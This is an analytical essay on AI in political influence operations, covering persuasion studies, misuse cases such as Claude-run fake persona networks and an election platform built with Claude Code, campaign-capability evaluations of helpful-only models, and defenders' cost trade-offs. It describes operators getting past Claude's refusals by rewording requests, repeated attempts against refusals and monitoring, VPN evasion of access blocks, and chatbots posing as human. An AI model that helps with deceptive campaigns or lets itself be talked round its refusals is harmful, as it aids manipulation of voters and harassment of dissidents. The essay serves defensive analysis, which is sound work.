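A political campaign or a foreign operator can already buy adverts, so the useful question is whether a chatbot is more persuasive. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 10,417 people, in which chatbots using Claude 3.5 and 3.7 were about as persuasive as campaign videos.

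Newer models did beat the adverts. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. Support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state rate for college tuition rose by 20.3 percentage points after a chat and 13.5 after an advert. Opposition to a higher minimum wage rose by 13.6 points after a chat and an estimated 5.9 after an advert from an earlier study. These are shares of people who took a side, so they aren't comparable with the 0–100 scale in *Levers*.

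The models had improved, but they also wrote more, which could account for some of the gain. In the first of the newer experiments, the chatbot typically wrote 614 words per conversation, compared with fewer than 300 in the earlier study.

The advantage of using facts only partly held up. The instruction that worked best in *Levers* helped Claude and Grok slightly but cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7. An operator can't assume a technique that works with one model will work with another.

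Influence operations have traditionally relied on people, so comparing AI with human persuaders is a better measure of uplift. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest such comparison, based on 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The best human persuaders were offered prizes of up to £1,000. On a 0–100 scale, ordinary survey workers moved their partners 4.7 points and professional canvassers moved theirs 6.9. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved theirs 8.3 points after about eight hours of paid research, while AI moved people about 13 points.

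The debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place. They reached 9.7 points, still about 4 behind.

The AI won mainly by writing more. It averaged 294 words a reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37.

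A fake account that replies with 300 words in under a second doesn't look like a real voter, so an operator who wants a persona to pass as human has to give up the speed and length that put AI ahead of the debaters. But few troll farms employ world-champion debaters, and the slowed-down AI was still about twice as persuasive as ordinary survey workers, although that comparison is rough because they took part in different experiments. For a typical operator, then, AI could make one-to-one conversations more persuasive as well as cheaper.

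### Lasting effects and political action

Persuasion fades quickly. In *Levers*, GPT-4o kept between 36% and 42% of its effect after a month. In the experiment with Claude 3.5, support for in-state tuition was up by about 13 points right after the chat but only about 5 points five weeks later. The comparison with human experts has the longest follow-up, at five to ten months. By then, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a statistically undetectable 0.4, reducing AI's lead to 1.5 points.

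An operator who wants to influence an election therefore does best to reach people shortly before they vote, as with the Talarico video.

Changing an opinion is different from getting someone to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing meant entering a name and email address on a separate website. The chats raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

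The researchers found no correlation between how many opinions a version of the chatbot changed and how many petition signatures it won. Facts worked best for changing opinions but worst for getting signatures. The chats mostly changed the opinions of people who disagreed, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already agreed.

An operation that reaches only sympathisers can therefore still have an effect by getting them to act. An opinion survey would not measure this effect. But signing a petition takes a minute, and these results may not extend to joining a protest or voting.

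### Why the effects shrink outside the laboratory

Participants in the experiments on conversation were all paid to chat. Chen and colleagues measured what happens when people can choose whether to chat. They ran adverts through Meta, Facebook's parent company, that offered users a dollar to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages.

At that rate, if a million people saw the advert, about 8,800 would have a conversation. With the 5-point effect that remained after five weeks, the operator would have moved about 440 of them.

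Chen and colleagues nevertheless estimate that chatbots are cheaper than adverts, at $48 to $74 per persuaded voter compared with $100. That ranking depends on assumptions that favour chatbots. They asked 12 experts how much of a video advert's effect in a survey would carry over to real viewers and used the lowest answer, 1%, but assumed that the chatbot's entire effect would carry over. The experts' median answer was 14%, which would make adverts much cheaper than chatbots, at about $7 per persuaded voter.

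In many experiments, participants also know that they are talking to an AI, which seems to matter less than one might expect. Chen and colleagues had some chatbots claim to be human, and these were just as persuasive as those that said they were AI. Knowing that a chatbot is *trying to persuade* could matter more. Participants in the *Nature* study knew this in advance, which may have put them on their guard or made them pay closer attention.

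Study participants also usually hear only one side before they answer, whereas in a real campaign the other side replies, and friends and journalists add their own views. Follow-up surveys capture some of this because participants have gone back to their ordinary lives, and by then much of the effect has usually disappeared.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, is the best test so far of whether laboratory effects carry over outside the laboratory. The researchers built a chatbot with web search and a phone app, and 3,160 registered voters from three US states took part. After four weeks of normal use, the researchers secretly told the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary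 chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation in a survey.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

A standard deviation measures how widely opinions vary. The single conversation had about ten times the effect of the eight-week campaign, whose effect was barely distinguishable from zero.

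The hidden campaign failed partly because basic income hardly ever came up. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4% of conversations and never mentioned it to 40% of the users. Exposure would have been even lower if the researchers hadn't added economic news and suggested topics to the app after the first five weeks. Chances to bring up politics may be even rarer elsewhere. The researchers cite a count by Anthropic in which about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026 were about elections or voting.

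But rarity explains only part of the result. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations on users who did get the message, about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The hidden arguments were short, typically 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. Users were also slightly more likely to say the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company whose chatbot argued harder would probably lose more customers.

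The experiment simulated an AI company manipulating its own users, which an influence operation normally can't do. The closest equivalent in an operation is a persona that chats about football or recipes and occasionally brings up politics. It would have the same trouble finding natural openings. It could look for people already talking about politics, but the researchers paid their participants to have ten conversations a week, and a persona couldn't count on anyone coming back that often.

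An AI company also has far more users than an influence operation has followers. If a company with 100 million users changed the minds of 1% of them, that would be a million people, so even a tiny effect could matter. At that rate, an operation with a few thousand followers would change the minds of a few dozen.

Researchers draw different conclusions from this evidence. Chen and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that newer models pose a potential threat to democratic societies. In November, Velez and colleagues concluded that survey experiments probably overstate the danger. Joshua Kalla co-wrote both papers, so the researchers don't form two opposing camps. In *Levers*, Hackenburg and colleagues had already warned that few people might choose to sit through long political discussions with a chatbot. Researchers disagree less about how persuasive AI is in a conversation than about how many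 such conversations will take place, and the field experiment is the stronger evidence on the second question.

The laboratory results apply most directly where an operator already has someone's attention and trust. The MEK operators who impersonated a real activist and talked to the activist's contacts had both. The contacts had a reason to reply and no reason to suspect a machine, but there were few such contacts.

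### Russia's Twitter campaign in 2016

The best evidence on a real operation's effect on voters comes from the Internet Research Agency's campaign before the 2016 US election, which human staff wrote. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) used survey answers from 1,496 Americans before and during the campaign, and posts from the accounts each of them followed, to check whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds changed their minds more. No comparable field study exists for a covert operation that used AI.

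A small share of users accounted for most of the exposure to the agency's posts. The study estimates that at least 32 million American Twitter users could have seen one in the eight months before the election, but 1% of the respondents accounted for 70% of the exposure, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day (the median was zero), compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

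Strong Republicans received about nine times as many of the posts as Democrats or independents did, and most of those Republicans presumably supported Trump already. The people most likely to see propaganda and pay attention to it are often those who already agree with it. The calculation at the start of this section therefore overstates how many minds propaganda changes, because it multiplies averages as if the factors were independent.

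Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's positions on issues, their sense of how far apart the candidates were, or their vote. The estimated effect on the vote was 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% range from 1.15 points against him to 0.78 points in his favour.

That range is consistent with a small effect, but not with one large enough to decide the election. Only about 21% of American adults used Twitter, so even an effect of 0.78 points among its users would be about 0.16 points among all adults. Trump's narrowest win was in Michigan, by about 0.23 points, and Hillary Clinton would also have needed states such as Wisconsin, which he won by 0.77 points.

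The study is less conclusive about political opinions. For nearly all the issues, it rules out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations, but the effect of the hidden chatbot campaign was only about a sixth of that, and the study could have missed a shift that small.

The researchers also couldn't randomly assign people to see Russian propaganda, so people with more exposure may have differed from others in ways that hid an effect. They knew which posts were available in a person's feed but not which ones the person read. They studied only Twitter, leaving out Facebook and the hacking of Democrats' emails.

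Using AI, the agency could have written far more posts with fewer staff, and its English would have been better. But most people in the study saw its posts because an ordinary account they followed had retweeted them. More posts would have helped only if people with different followers had retweeted them.

### Aims that opinion surveys miss

An operation can fail to change anyone's view of a candidate and still do harm. Discussing their own results, Eady and colleagues suggest that Russia's 2016 influence campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked. Years of argument about the interference raised doubts about whether Trump had won legitimately, and may have made people more willing to believe claims of fraud in 2020.

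This is plausible, but the study didn't test it, and American politicians and journalists did most of the arguing. It would also be hard to credit AI with such an effect, because an operation that sows distrust by becoming famous depends on publicity, and a clumsy campaign that investigators expose may do as well as a skilful one. Defenders can limit this harm by saying plainly how few people an operation reached.

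Harassment doesn't depend on persuasion. The Chinese operators who spread a false obituary for Jie Lijian and filed complaints against Hui Bo's account didn't need to persuade either dissident of anything. A better measure of their success is whether the targets posted less, withdrew from public life or lost contact with their supporters. Many hostile messages can intimidate someone even if each one is badly written. AI's ability to produce text in bulk may therefore help more with harassment than with changing opinions, although the operator still needs enough working accounts to send the messages.

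Other operations try to make a fringe opinion look popular. Readers who see hundreds of similar comments may keep their own opinion but conclude that most people disagree, and then stop speaking up. Researchers could test for this by showing one group a page of genuine comments, a second group the same page with AI-written comments added, and a third group the page with comments by human propagandists added instead. They could then ask people what they think *others* believe and whether they would share their own opinion in public. Comparing the second and third groups would measure AI's uplift over human propagandists.

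## Running the whole chain with AI agents

Most operators still move work from one stage to the next themselves. According to Anthropic, the lone operator in Kenya had Claude present tweets in batches of 50 with a button that copied them all, apparently so someone could paste them into X. An AI *agent* can also post the tweets itself. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as software that posts from an account, and to files where it keeps notes between sessions. It can carry out a task, check the result and try again without waiting for a person.

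An operator who links the stages with AI agents has fewer people to coordinate, can adjust content as soon as results come in, and can give every account a memory of whom it has talked to.

Using an AI agent can reduce the coordination a team needs. If ten people all need to consult one another, there are 45 pairs who have to keep in touch, or n(n − 1)/2 for a team of n. If all ten work from one agent's instructions instead, there are ten connections. The reduction is smaller in practice, because troll farms have managers who already do some of the coordinating.

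Feedback is of limited use unless the operation already has an audience. Suppose an operator wants to know which of two slogans draws more replies, and the true rates are 1% and 2% of views. The operator needs about 2,300 views of each slogan to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. An account with a large following can get those from one post. The weakest account in the Rybar network, at 57 views a post, would need about 40 posts per slogan. An agent that revises its posts every hour learns almost nothing if hardly anyone sees them, and fake views don't help.

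### Personas that choose when to react

The "influence-as-a-service" operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025 ran about 100 personas on Facebook and X. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Exploited to Operate 100+ Fake Political Personas* (2025) reports that Claude wrote replies in each persona's voice and native language, and also wrote prompts for two image generators. It also decided whether a persona should like, comment on or share a real user's post, which Anthropic called "especially novel".

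The operators kept a structured record of each persona's traits, past interactions and political themes. This kept each persona consistent across both platforms and let the operators update many personas at once. They also instructed the personas to respond with humour or sarcasm when someone accused them of being bots.

The operation seems to have been a business with clients in several countries, and Anthropic identified at least four campaigns. Some personas promoted the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business and criticised European regulation. Others supported Albanian figures or Kenyan politicians. The personas mostly expressed moderate views, and the operators cared more about keeping accounts active than about going viral. Anthropic thought the campaigns looked like the work of state-affiliated groups but couldn't establish who was behind them.

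Simple bots could already like and repost automatically, but they followed fixed rules, such as reposting anything with a certain hashtag. Judging whether a persona would plausibly react to a given post used to take a paid employee. Claude did that job for 100 personas, so it probably helped a lot with running accounts, although nobody has published how many employees it replaced.

The benefit to the operators is less clear. The personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, but that figure measures the personas' activity and presumably includes users who never noticed a persona's like. A total of 20,000 accounts would average only 200 per persona. None of the content went viral, according to an Anthropic statement quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, but this doesn't prove the operation failed, since the operators weren't aiming for virality. A better test would be how many real users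 replied to the same persona more than once.

### Teams that share an agent

A team can also share an agent's memory. The MEK operators used a shared agent platform called "Viktor", which ran on Claude. Anthropic found that Viktor's long-term memory files let the agent keep producing content without a person directing each session. One operator loaded the MEK's founding doctrine into the memory as "strategic base data" for colleagues to reuse.

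Anthropic found the same playbook in every workspace, even though the operators didn't share account infrastructure or show visible signs of working together. With a central setup like this, people who produce content don't need to coordinate with one another or even know one another. The separation probably also makes the operation safer, since anyone who is caught has few names to give. But investigators can link the operators by matching their playbooks.

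Sharing an agent isn't known to have won the operation an audience. Anthropic put the operation in Category Two of the Breakout Scale and couldn't confirm how much real engagement its amplifying accounts drew.

An automated operation can also run for months without feedback. The Bangladeshi operator scheduled videos far in advance, so a video queued in June for July couldn't reflect how viewers had reacted in the meantime. The operator was still confident, writing that "no one knows the news is fake". Anthropic rated this operation Category Three because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms, but it found no evidence that they had spread beyond those accounts.

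### One platform for every stage

The Malaysian election platform (GTG-84005) came closest to covering the whole chain. Anthropic traced it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul. The operators presented it as a tool against disinformation, but in their own documents they advertised a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem". They built much of it with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

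| Stage | What the platform did | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and management | Used census data and millions of voter records to find divisions over race, religion and royalty in all 222 constituencies | A targeting system of unknown accuracy |
| Content | Rewrote news for Malaysia Pulse, and invented dossiers on an opposition politician and civil society groups | Published articles, and allegations for which Claude's own research found no support |
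| Accounts and fronts | Ran about 1,000 fake accounts on X | Accounts that reposted the platform's material |
| Distribution | Inflated views and likes | Category Two, with no sign of spread into real communities |
| Persuasion | Aimed messages at voters by constituency | No evidence of any effect |

Claude refused some of the requests. For instance, it identified one dossier as material for political defamation and objected to language that openly described a psychological operation. The operators negotiated milder wording and kept working towards the same capability.

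The low reach may be partly due to a lack of time. The Malaysia Pulse domain dates from 10 May 2026, and Anthropic's report covers disruptions up to August, so the site had less than four months to build an audience. Its YouTube channel had published only one video.

The company's business may be another reason, since large numbers on a dashboard can impress a customer even if no voter has changed their mind. BBS sold access to the platform. It also pursued a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success.

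The case also fits the bottleneck model, in which the most constrained stage limits the whole operation. Software simultaneously expanded the platform's capacity for research, writing and running accounts, but it did not give the 1,000 accounts real followers.

More automated operations don't seem to have had wider reach in Anthropic's other cases either. The French agency's 70 automated news sites stayed in Category Two, like the MEK's shared agent. The Bangui operation, whose coordinator personally chose each topic, reached Category Four because it had a radio station. Nine selected cases can't establish a rule, and state-backed operators may have less need to automate. But Anthropic noticed something similar in the same report's hacking cases. Autonomy increased the speed and scale of attacks, yet a person had directed every step in several of the most serious ones.

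### Can a model run a campaign alone?

Real cases show only what operators tried before someone caught them. Anthropic therefore began testing whether models could plan and run a campaign without human prompting. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported the first results in April.

The tests give a model tools for using simulated social media platforms, with obstacles such as moderation. In one scenario, the model has to use fake grassroots activity to depress turnout and enthusiasm for a candidate. In the other, it has to find and inflame divisions between a country's groups. Anthropic measures raw ability with a "helpful-only" model, a test version whose training to refuse harmful requests has been reduced.

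*Agentic Influence Campaigns* gives the early scores. It summarizes the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document in which the developer reports the model's test results. Each of its scores is the average share of 70 success criteria that the model met.

| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression | Polarisation | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59.5% | 42.1% | 51% |
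| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.4% | 33.7% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.8% | 34.0% | 38% |

Mythos Preview still needed substantial human direction for most operational steps. It couldn't effectively manage personas and networks by itself, deliver content in a coordinated way, or deceive people individually at scale. Outside evaluators agreed. These weaknesses were mainly in accounts and distribution, the stages where real operators also struggle.

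For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic made the test harder and more realistic. The model now had to find phone numbers and email addresses before opening accounts, and the simulated platforms could ban it or limit how often it posted. The model could read replies to its posts, and the operator could change the campaign's objective halfway through. Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels and reported the median score, out of 32 points, at the hardest level. These scores aren't comparable with the earlier percentages.

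| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression (out of 32) | Polarisation (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

The last row comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 placed Opus 5.5 above Opus 5 and slightly below Mythos 5.1.

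Anthropic compares these results with two thresholds. A Tier 1 model can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors. A Tier 2 model can run a deceptive operation from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and can also build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

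Anthropic judged Opus 5 "well below the capability needed to run an autonomous operation". Mythos 5.1 scored only 6 points higher in one scenario and 2.5 in the other, which put it in the Tier 2 range. But Anthropic called the result inconclusive, because the model's score was close to the highest the test could measure and Claude simulated the people it was trying to influence.

Both are good reasons for caution, but a test with too low a ceiling can understate a model's ability, while tests on simulated people may overstate it if they are easier to manipulate than real ones. So "inconclusive" doesn't mean that the model probably falls short. Mythos 5.1 can carry out nearly all the scored steps in a simulated campaign, but whether it can gain and exploit the trust of real people is untested.

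Evidence from outside the laboratory covers only part of that question. In an espionage case reported by Anthropic, an operator aligned with the Chinese government, who spoke no Arabic, used Claude to try to recruit people in Syria with access to Uyghur armed units. Over several days, Claude drafted messages in the regional dialect, translated the replies, and played the role of an Arabic-speaking expert to check the messages for mistakes. Claude supplied much of the skill needed to hold the conversations, but the operator chose the targets and directed the work.

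The fully trained models almost entirely refused the campaign tests. Mythos Preview's score fell to nearly zero, and later models also declined both scenarios. This is reassuring about users who openly ask for a campaign to suppress votes, but less so about users who hide their purpose or ask for one harmless-looking piece at a time. The Malaysian operators, for example, succeeded by rewording their requests. An operator could also use an open-weight model that doesn't refuse, but it would still need to be good enough to run a campaign.

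The scores show that newer models are better at the work, but no human team attempted the same campaigns, so the scores don't measure how much these models would help an experienced operator.

### Simulated citizens

Anthropic's scores rate how well a model carries out a campaign. In IO Factory, Olejnik and colleagues also simulated how a campaign affects opinion. The language model Gemma 4 31B controls the participants. *Civilians* are ordinary users, each with a persona, an account and a place in a network of followers. *Operators* look like ordinary users but receive private instructions. A *manager* reads summaries of the campaign's progress and, without ever posting itself, sends the operators new guidance, providing the feedback that links the stages.

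The campaign has ten phases. Operators first study the population, draft narratives and set up accounts. They then publish their first campaign posts, relay one another's material, join civilians' conversations, amplify the message and step back while the material circulates. The manager reviews the results and can send the campaign back to an earlier phase. A final evaluation ends the run.

Each civilian has a score from 0 to 10 for each opinion in the study. When a civilian encounters a relevant post, the score changes by:

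movement = persuasiveness × trust in source × civilian's weight × repetition × update rate × direction × confidence

The language model rates how persuasive the post is, which way it pushes opinion, and how certain that assessment is. *Repetition* is a weight that shrinks when a civilian sees the same post again, down to a set minimum. The *civilian's weight* is how readily that civilian's views change, and the *update rate* sets how readily this opinion changes for everyone.

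The researchers calculated a campaign's directional lift by subtracting the score change in its matched baseline run, which had no operators or manager, from the change in the campaign run. They reversed the sign when the campaign's aim was to lower a score. In one set of runs, the operators tried to raise both trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and in a separate set they tried to lower trust in public institutions. Each set had 13 matched pairs, with 10,000 civilians in every run and 1,000 operators in each campaign.

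| Campaign's aim | Directional lift (0–10 scale) | Share of measured encounters that changed a score |
|---|---|---|
| Raise trust in Russia | 0.130 | 33.5% |
| Raise support for eating insects | 0.132 | 29.3% |
| Lower trust in public institutions | 0.336 | 90.4% |

All three shifts were statistically significant. Even in the simulator, no single phase mattered most in every campaign. Most of the shift on Russia and insects came when operators first published content, but the largest shift on public institutions came during amplification.

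The shifts are small given such favourable conditions. The simulation had one operator for every ten civilians, and about half of the civilians had a recorded interaction with an operator's account. The Malaysian platform had about as many accounts as the simulated campaign, but in a country with millions of voters.

Their size also depends on the update rate the researchers chose. Doubling that rate would double how far each encounter moved a score, until the score reached the end of the scale. Statistical significance shows only that the operators moved simulated civilians consistently under the chosen rules.

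Another problem is that the same model, Gemma, wrote the operators' posts, chose what civilians did next and judged how persuasive the posts were. If it overrates a certain kind of argument, that error affects both the campaign and the measurement of its success. The researchers want to check the model's judgments against people's.

Even human data wouldn't fully solve this, because a simulator's estimates depend on which data it is tuned to match. For example, a simulator tuned to the single open conversation in the experiment by Velez and colleagues would have overestimated the effect of their eight-week hidden campaign roughly tenfold.

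The simulator is more useful for comparing versions of a campaign under the same assumptions. For instance, it could help isolate the value of feedback. The published baseline removes both the operators and the manager, so the lift could come entirely from 1,000 extra accounts pushing a message. A third set of runs, with operators but no manager, would show whether revising the plan added anything.

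### AI swarms and the missing audience

The strongest warning about linked agents is *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*. Its 22 authors include three of the seven behind IO Factory. An *AI swarm* is a group of agents that keep stable identities and work towards a shared goal. Olejnik and colleagues, who build on the article, explain that a swarm's accounts can push one narrative, or make a view look more popular than it is, while each account looks like an independent person. The accounts can do this by writing in different voices and joining a discussion at different times.

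Several parts of this already exist. The 2025 network had lasting personas that reacted to individual posts, and the MEK operators had a shared memory. Mythos 5.1 can adapt to bans in a simulated campaign. Detection is also a weakness, since detectors that looked for copied text or simultaneous posting missed the reworded campaigns in the *TeleTwin* experiment.

The main objection is that a swarm still needs accounts that survive and people who see them. Passing a phone check costs only cents on many platforms, but followers are much harder to get. A thousand agents that reply mainly to each other have little real audience, just like Spamouflage's old bots, though their conversations are better written.

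Defenders of the warning can answer that a swarm doesn't need its own followers if it comments on other people's posts, where their readers can see it. If a post about a local election has 40 genuine comments, ten agents with one comment each would supply a fifth of the discussion, and 60 would supply more than half. On a national politician's post with 20,000 comments, the same 60 would supply about 0.3%. Swarms may therefore be more dangerous in local politics or small online communities than in a presidential race.

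This answer only partly meets the objection. The operation still depends on a platform leaving the accounts up and showing their comments to readers, and X apparently suspended all the Tech and Tariffs accounts that OpenAI checked. Seeing several similar comments also may not change what a reader believes about public opinion.

Operators can also recruit real people to post for them. Olejnik and colleagues describe "cyborg propaganda", in which people post centrally written AI content from their own accounts, giving the operation genuine profiles and existing followers. A similar practice is already a business in Kenya, where agencies commonly pay local influencers to manipulate narratives, according to Anthropic. But the operator has to find, pay and trust these people, which brings back much of the coordination work that agents were supposed to remove.

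None of the agent-run networks that Anthropic has described is known to have built a large real following. This supports the objection only moderately, because a swarm would need months to become part of a community and Anthropic shut some of these operations down early. The most informative case would be a network that had run undisturbed for a year or more. Investigators could check whether its accounts had gained real followers and whether the same people kept coming back to talk to them.

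## Where intervention costs defenders least

According to a report by Goldstein and colleagues (2023), written with OpenAI, a language model is useful to an influence operation only if four conditions hold: a suitable model exists, the operator has reliable access to it, its output reaches people, and the output affects what they believe. Defenders can intervene at each step.

| Step | Some possible measures |
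|---|---|
| Model | Make models stick closer to the facts; plant traces in training data that make a model's output detectable; control access to AI hardware |
| Access | Restrict how people may use models; close security holes; agree on norms for releasing models |
| Dissemination | Identify AI content jointly; require proof that a user is a real person; attach records of origin to files |
| Belief | Teach media literacy; give consumers AI tools of their own |

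Goldstein and colleagues suggested asking whether each of these ideas is technically feasible, whether it is politically and legally feasible, what harm it could do, and how much it would reduce the threat, but they didn't rate the ideas. These questions help weed out bad ideas, but a defender with a fixed budget also has to choose between decent ones.

### One test for every measure

For that choice, defenders need to know what a measure costs them, how often it catches an operation, what the operator must spend to recover, and what it costs legitimate users. A simple ratio combines the four:

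cost imposed per dollar = (catch rate × operator's recovery cost) / (defender's cost + cost to legitimate users)

An example operation has 300 new accounts on X, a Telegram channel with 15,000 real followers, and a chatbot account for writing. Replacing an X account takes a ten-cent phone verification and five minutes of work at $5.47 an hour, the midpoint of Musser's wage range. Winning back each follower costs $1 in advertising. If the operator loses the chatbot account, moving to an open-weight model costs $500. The other figures in the table are also illustrative.

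| Measure | Defender's cost | Catch rate | Recovery cost | Cost to legitimate users | Cost imposed per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the X accounts | $1,000 | 90% | $167 | $60 | $0.14 |
| Ban the chatbot account | $1,000 | 50% | $500 | $100 | $0.23 |
| Remove the Telegram channel | $5,000 | 30% | $15,000 | $500 | $0.82 |
| Ban the chatbot account and tip off Telegram | $6,000 | 50% for the account, 60% for the channel | $500 and $15,000 | $600 | $1.40 |

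The last row assumes that a tip from the AI company raises Telegram's chance of catching the channel from 30% to 90%. The company finds the operation only half the time, so the average chance is 60%. The ban does little by itself, but the tip that comes with it makes the expensive measure much more effective.

The result depends most on the cost of replacing followers. If the operator has already told followers about a backup channel, recovery might cost $3,000 instead of $15,000, and removing the original channel would cost the operator only 16 cents for each dollar the defender spends. The ratio also leaves out the harm that a measure prevents. A platform that delays an operation by a week just before an election may prevent a lot of harm, even if the operator recovers cheaply afterwards.

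### Why the cheapest stage may not be the one AI helps most

If AI makes a stage of an influence operation ten times faster, the operator can also replace what defenders destroy at that stage about ten times faster. Deleting posts never did much damage to a troll farm, and it does almost none now that an unreviewed AI post costs a fraction of a cent.

AI has done less to speed up the work of building a following, long-standing accounts and relationships with editors, so an operator who loses these still needs months or a lot of money to replace them. Defenders may therefore get the most for their effort by intervening at this stage.

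One exception is that defenders can try to cut off an operator's access to the AI tool instead of deleting its output. This does more damage to operators who rely on the tool more. But Musser found that the threat of detection loses most of its deterrent effect once an operator has a good open-weight substitute.

### How well refusals hold up

Once a company has trained a model to refuse, each refusal takes very few resources. How often the model refuses harmful requests depends on how the user asks. In its April 2026 tests, Anthropic gave two Claude models 300 harmful election-related requests, such as writing election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as writing campaign material. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600, and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8% of them.

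Anthropic also simulated longer conversations in which a user works towards an influence operation step by step. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90% of the time. A harmful plan is harder to recognise when each request covers only a small part of it.

A persistent operator can try again. If every attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 46% chance of at least one success. At 10% per attempt, the chance would be 65%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model may refuse one kind of request every time and comply with another every time. Each attempt also gives the company another chance to detect the operator. If its monitoring flagged only 5% of attempts, ten attempts would have a 40% chance of raising at least one flag. Anthropic adds monitoring of this kind once a model is in use, so 90% and 94% aren't the catch rates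 of the whole system.

The 300 legitimate requests matter just as much, because a campaign volunteer and a covert operator may both ask for 20 posts praising a candidate. Opus 4.7 handled all 300 correctly, which is encouraging, but that result is still consistent with a true error rate of up to about 1%, or 10,000 mistakes per million legitimate requests.

Blocking whole countries does much worse on the test. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the operators of Data Center Bandwagon used VPNs, which hide a user's location, to get round OpenAI's block on users in China. Users linked to Iranian state institutions did the same with Claude. A VPN costs a few dollars a month, but students and journalists who obey the rules lose access completely. Companies may have other reasons for these blocks, but as a defence against influence operations, they mostly hinder legitimate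 users.

### What operators' prompts give away

The Iranian users hid their location at the network level, but Anthropic found that they repeatedly named their cities, institutions and jobs in conversations with the chatbot, and asked for documents with their institutions' branding in the footer. Operators who want useful help have to explain the task, and the explanation often reveals who they are.

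This is the best argument for monitoring, even though operators can switch to other models. Goldstein and colleagues predicted in 2023 that propagandists would turn to open-source models if companies restricted the best ones. The Chinese law enforcement user's reports of open-weight models confirmed this prediction, and OpenAI's refusal barely delayed the campaign against Takaichi.

The user later returned with a status report that named a hashtag, which investigators could search for. OpenAI found an X account that had used the hashtag in five posts on 19 November 2025. The account's only earlier posts were nine replies in January attacking a dissident known as Teacher Li and the human rights group Safeguard Defenders. The user had separately described efforts against both. The account therefore linked a new campaign against a Japanese politician to older harassment of Chinese dissidents.

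If OpenAI had banned the user right after the refusal, it would never have seen the report. Investigators therefore have a reason to wait, but the operator keeps using the product while they do. Waiting makes sense when the user is polishing office reports, but is much harder to defend when the user is forging documents or compiling files on people whom the security forces might arrest.

Monitoring has drawbacks for other users too. Automated systems have to scan ordinary conversations to find the few linked to influence operations, and some people with good reasons to discuss politics privately may stop using the service. Careful operators are likely to leave first. With each public account of how an operator was caught, others learn to run a model on their own hardware, so the intelligence gained from monitoring may become less valuable over time.

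### Verification and takedowns

Phone checks cost platforms little but add only about ten cents to the price of a fake X account. Stronger checks would cost operators more, such as the "proof of personhood" Goldstein and colleagues mention, which would require users to show they are real people before posting. An operator could no longer open 300 accounts with 300 purchased phone numbers, but could still rent or buy accounts from people who had passed the check.

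A badly designed identity check could seriously harm legitimate users. Exiled activists often post anonymously because a government might punish their relatives. If a platform keeps a copy of everyone's passport, one leak could identify them. Many of the people the check is meant to protect from harassment by Chinese and Iranian operators are in this position.

Takedowns are the most common response to an existing network. In *Counter-FIMI*, a review for the NATO StratCom centre in Riga, Colley (2026) calls the likely result "slowdowns rather than shutdowns". Spamouflage, which had hundreds of thousands of accounts across more than 50 sites and platforms, kept operating at scale after major takedowns, as did Doppelganger, the Russian network of cloned news sites. Many of Doppelganger's clones were so basic that their makers may have expected to lose them and spent little effort on them.

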